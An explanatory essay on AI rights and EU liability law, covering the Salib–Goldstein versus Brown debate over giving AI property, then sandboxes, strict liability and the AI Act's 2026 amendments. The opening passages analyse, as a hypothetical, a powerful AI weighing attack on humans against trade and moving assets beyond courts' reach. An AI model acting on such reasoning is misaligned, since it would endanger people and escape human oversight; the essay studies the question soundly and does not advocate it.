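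The result depends on how much the AI values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of the simple version and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the AI is very patient. If it values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, which is less than the value of attacking. Salib and Goldstein describe their numbers as schematic, and real trades might be so frequent that each loses very little value relative to the last. They also acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their final game, since neither side wants to hold back while the other attacks.

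Salib and Goldstein largely agree with Brown on weak AI. They would grant an AI rights as soon as it can use them to its own benefit, well before it is dangerous. They also think that rights make no difference to an AI so powerful that it has nothing to fear from humans and nothing to gain from trade. They disagree with Brown about systems in between, which humans can no longer reliably control but can still hurt or reward. Brown regards the loss of control as a reason to refuse ownership. Salib and Goldstein reply, in effect, that an AI without property has nothing to lose, so the law cannot deter it with penalties. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on an AI improving its own capabilities without human oversight.

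Brown's premises suggest an answer, though he did not write it himself. Denying a strong AI ownership cannot stop it from possessing assets, but it can make them harder to use. Banks could not lawfully open accounts in the AI's name, and people who traded with it would risk losing what they bought. If the AI were a legal owner, it could call on courts and police to protect its growing wealth. A fine would deter it only if a court could collect the money, which is doubtful if the AI can move its money beyond the law's reach.

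This is a good answer for an AI that no court can reach. It is less convincing for one that obeys no guardian but would still give up a profitable trade to avoid a fine, as a large company might. Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade reduces conflict comes from humans, such as those in Indian cities where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less violence between them today. Those traders could not copy themselves or redesign their minds, so the evidence is only a loose guide to how an AI with property would behave.

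## Liability for high-risk AI and testing under supervision

When an AI system causes harm, the victim goes uncompensated unless a person or company pays. Brown first approached this problem through banking. In *Banking on AI*, Truby, Brown and Dahdal (2020) argued that governments should adopt binding rules for AI in finance before the technology caused serious damage. Banks were already using AI to assess borrowers, recommend investments and look for money laundering. Existing financial and data protection laws applied, but the new international principles on AI, such as transparency and human oversight, were voluntary.

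They mainly argue that moderate rules now would be better even for the industry, because if AI set off a shock like the financial crisis of 2007–2008, governments would respond with rules heavy enough to stifle useful products. The crisis is good evidence that governments regulate heavily after a disaster, but banks were already under extensive regulation before 2007, so it is poor evidence that early rules prevent one. The paper does not draft the rules it calls for.

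It is more specific about who should be covered, proposing equal rules for banks that use AI to serve customers, banks that use it to comply with the law, and regulators that use it to monitor banks. If regulators alone were exempt from human oversight, for instance, an automated system might investigate a bank over transactions that a human official would have recognized as acceptable.

Truby and colleagues mostly raise questions about liability. A financial adviser has to act in the client's interest, but nobody can check this if the advice comes from a "black box", a system whose reasoning people cannot follow. It is also unclear who is at fault if the system has changed its own settings since the programmer wrote it. They warn that if the owner always pays, owners will keep AI under constant human control and lose much of its benefit. Ordinary rules about fault can deal with one of their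 two court examples, in which an adviser wrongly deleted a risk control and clients were not told. The other, a dispute over $20 million that a client lost through a trading algorithm, had not yet come to trial.

### Who pays for an unforeseen injury

The 2021 sandbox paper by Truby, Brown, Ibrahim and Caudevilla Parellada proposes an answer that depends on the difference between fault-based and strict liability. Under fault-based liability, a defendant pays for harm only if it failed to take the care the law requires, whereas under strict liability it pays regardless.

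Suppose a start-up sells an AI tool that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. The tool is opaque, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen that it fails on pictures from one model of phone. It classifies a patient's melanoma as harmless, and the delay in treatment costs him €600,000 in lost earnings and care.

Under fault-based liability, the firm owes nothing because it was careful, so the patient bears the €600,000, apart from anything his own insurance or the state covers. Under strict liability, the firm owes him the full amount. If it has only €250,000 and no insurance, it goes bankrupt and he is still €350,000 short.

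A regulatory sandbox adds a supervised test, for a limited time and on a limited number of people, before a tool goes on sale. The four propose that a careful firm should not be liable for an injury in the sandbox, so the patient would bear the loss, as under fault-based liability. Once the tool had passed its tests and gone on sale, the firm would be strictly liable for injuries.

### Why they want testing before liability

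The four begin with the effect of strict liability on small firms. A large company can pay a claim that would bankrupt a start-up. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023), the four think strict liability would effectively ban the development of black-box systems that are hard to test.

If, for example, the tool injures one patient in 10,000, the average cost is €60 per patient. A company with a million patients can expect about 100 claims and plan for them by adding roughly €60 to its price. A start-up with 10,000 patients should expect one claim, but it has a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more, which would cost it at least €1.2 million. Insurance could remove most of this disadvantage by pooling the risks of many small firms. But an insurer needs some idea of the injury rate, which nobody has for a new and opaque tool.

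Supervised testing is meant to supply the missing knowledge. A firm could use the sandbox to discover what its system does, try it in a particular application or learn how to comply with the law. The regulator would see the risks before the public was exposed to them. The four therefore argue that liability should arise only after successful testing and entry to the market. They want one scheme for the whole EU, so that firms are treated the same in every member state.

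The rarer a harm is, the less likely a test is to reveal it. A test on 500 patients would almost certainly catch a tool that fails one person in 50. If the tool injures one in 10,000, the same test has only about a 5% chance of producing an injury. If no one is injured, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the usual 95% standard, or 60 injuries among the start-up's 10,000 customers. Ruling out any rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without an injury. A sandbox is therefore good at finding common faults, while strict liability matters most for the rare ones it misses.

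Relief from liability during the test is probably also worth less than it seems. If one patient in 10,000 is injured, a 500-patient test causes €30,000 of harm on average. If the true rate is 0.6%, the test causes an average of three injuries and €1.8 million of harm, and the relief is valuable to the firm only because the patients bear that loss.

### What the four found wrong with the 2021 proposal

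The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act already included sandboxes, so the four were arguing about how to design them. They object that a firm in the sandbox would stay liable under existing law for harm to third parties, which they think removes much of the reason to join. One alternative they propose is fault-based liability during the test. This is milder than removing all liability before market entry, because a careless firm would still be liable.

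They also object to leaving sandboxes to the member states, which could each run them differently or not at all, and argue for a single European scheme instead. The proposal also lacked detail, leaving the Commission to write the rules later on who could enter a sandbox and how they would leave it.

The paper concedes that the proposal never expressly mentions strict liability. This weakens the case for urgency, since the burden the sandbox was meant to relieve was not in the text. However, the European Parliament had already asked in October 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. A cap would have limited the most the start-up could owe each victim, but it would not have helped with the €600,000 claim.

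### The evidence from existing sandboxes

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines.

Truby, Brown, Ibrahim and Caudevilla Parellada report that the sandbox supported over 700 firms and cut their time to market by 40%. The first figure probably covers the regulator's wider programme of help for innovators, because the sandbox itself had accepted fewer than 200 firms by 2021. The second is hard to interpret because the regulator chose which firms to admit and may have chosen those that were nearly ready. Faster entry is also not evidence that the products harmed fewer customers, and a sandbox would need to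 reduce harm to justify a change in liability.

Ahern finds little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. Two studies she cites link the opening of a sandbox to more venture capital for financial technology, which fits the claim that sandboxes help young firms. Policymakers have told the World Bank that the results for competition are mixed. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time and help only the firms inside them, while an advice service can reach many more.

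The paper's other British case comes from the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. It is a useful example of a firm and a regulator working through a legal problem together. But the Commissioner's sandbox does not decide whether an injured person receives damages, so the case cannot show whether relief from liability encourages innovation or what victims lose by it.

The four also use an estimate that the AI Act would add 17% to costs, from a study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The study measured the cost of complying with the Act's requirements, such as documentation and human oversight, but not the cost of paying for injuries, so the figure is not evidence about strict liability.

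CEPS later published *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) in response to a different paper, which had applied the 17% figure to all spending on AI. CEPS explained that the figure applies only to high-risk AI, which it assumed to be 10% of systems, and that only firms that didn't already meet any of the requirements would face the full 17%. If high-risk systems also account for 10% of spending, the cost is at most 1.7% of all spending on AI.

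The same clarification contains better evidence for the worry about small firms. CEPS put the cost of a completely new quality management system, the internal procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must have, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. Much of that cost doesn't shrink with the size of the firm. For the start-up with €250,000, it could be a bigger obstacle than liability during a test, and changing the liability rules wouldn't reduce that cost.

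### People hurt during the tests

The obvious difficulty with the proposal is that a patient injured in the sandbox by a careful firm bears the loss alone, even though he took the risk so that the firm, the regulator and later patients could learn from it. His consent doesn't resolve this, since nobody could have warned him of a danger that nobody had foreseen.

Clinical trials, the original model for sandboxes, protect an injured patient better. EU law requires member states to have insurance or a similar arrangement to compensate people harmed by taking part in a medicine trial. A sandbox could copy this. At the example's rate of injury, a fund would need about €30,000 on average for each 500-patient test, plus a reserve for worse-than-average outcomes. The fund would compensate the patient and protect the start-up from ruin, which seems better than making either of them bear the loss.

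The problem is avoidable for some systems. The firm could run the mole tool alongside dermatologists and compare its answers with theirs, without letting the tool affect anyone's care. This would expose many of the tool's errors before they could hurt a patient. It would not work as well for a surgical robot or a self-driving car, where the danger comes from what the machine does.

In *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act*, Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger used the draft Act to examine a case very close to the invented one, an AI system for detecting skin cancer. They saw considerable potential in the sandbox but also several legal problems, including blurred boundaries between jurisdictions.

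### Lenient regulators and false assurance

Countries may also compete for AI firms by running lenient sandboxes. Firms may then shop around for the national sandbox that suits them best, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". She notes that governments hope an early sandbox will attract AI businesses. Relief from liability would strengthen the incentive to compete, because a country could offer firms protection at the expense of people injured in the tests. The single scheme that the four want is a good answer to this objection, provided one authority runs it. If 27 supervisors applied common rules, one could still be lenient. Ahern prefers to keep national sandboxes and have the EU coordinate them more firmly.

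Consumers, developers and hospitals deciding whether to buy a tool may all take "tested under a regulator's supervision" to mean "safe". A test on 500 patients shows only that the tool has no common fault that the test could detect. Strict liability after the sale partly remedies this, because a firm that still has to pay for injuries has a reason to keep looking for them. This is the best argument for using a sandbox alongside strict liability, not in place of it.

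### The law in December 2026

The adopted AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others, whereas the 2021 proposal only permitted them. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council of the EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The deadline is now 2 August 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The main rules for high-risk AI will also apply later than planned, from December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

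The EU rejected the four's main request on liability. Firms in a sandbox remain liable for damage to third parties under applicable EU and national law. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports criticism that this may deter developers from joining. However, authorities may not fine participants for breaching the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith.

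This is closer to the four's milder alternative, fault-based liability inside the sandbox, than it first appears. Where national law already bases liability on fault, a careful firm in a sandbox will usually owe nothing, so the alternative would change the outcome only where the applicable law is stricter.

The 2026 amendments move somewhat towards a single scheme. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller firms. It would cover only systems the Office supervises, mainly those made by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. A start-up that built its mole tool on someone else's model would probably still need a national sandbox. The amendments also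 let developers test more kinds of high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox, including AI in regulated products. The preamble's passages on sandboxes include no change to liability.

Ahern doubts that firms will find the sandboxes attractive. The regulator cannot relax the law for them, and a system that leaves a sandbox isn't presumed to comply with the Act. A firm can get that presumption by following official technical standards, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. Until the others exist, a regulator's advice may be the best guidance a small firm can get.

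Two other laws were meant to deal with compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault as the basis for liability but made it easier to prove. A court could have ordered a firm to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and in some cases could have presumed that the firm's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still mostly governs fault-based claims, which is the fragmentation the four wanted to avoid.

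The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

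The directive comes close to the order the four proposed. A manufacturer can avoid this liability by showing that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A start-up that is only testing its mole tool may well qualify, although a test that is part of patients' real treatment would be a harder case. Once the start-up sells the tool, liability without fault applies.

Even then, the patient with the missed melanoma might lose. Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states can restrict this defence. The defence does not depend on what the start-up itself knew, so it fails if comparing photographs from different phones would have exposed the fault. The records of a sandbox test might be the patient's best evidence that such a comparison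 was possible.
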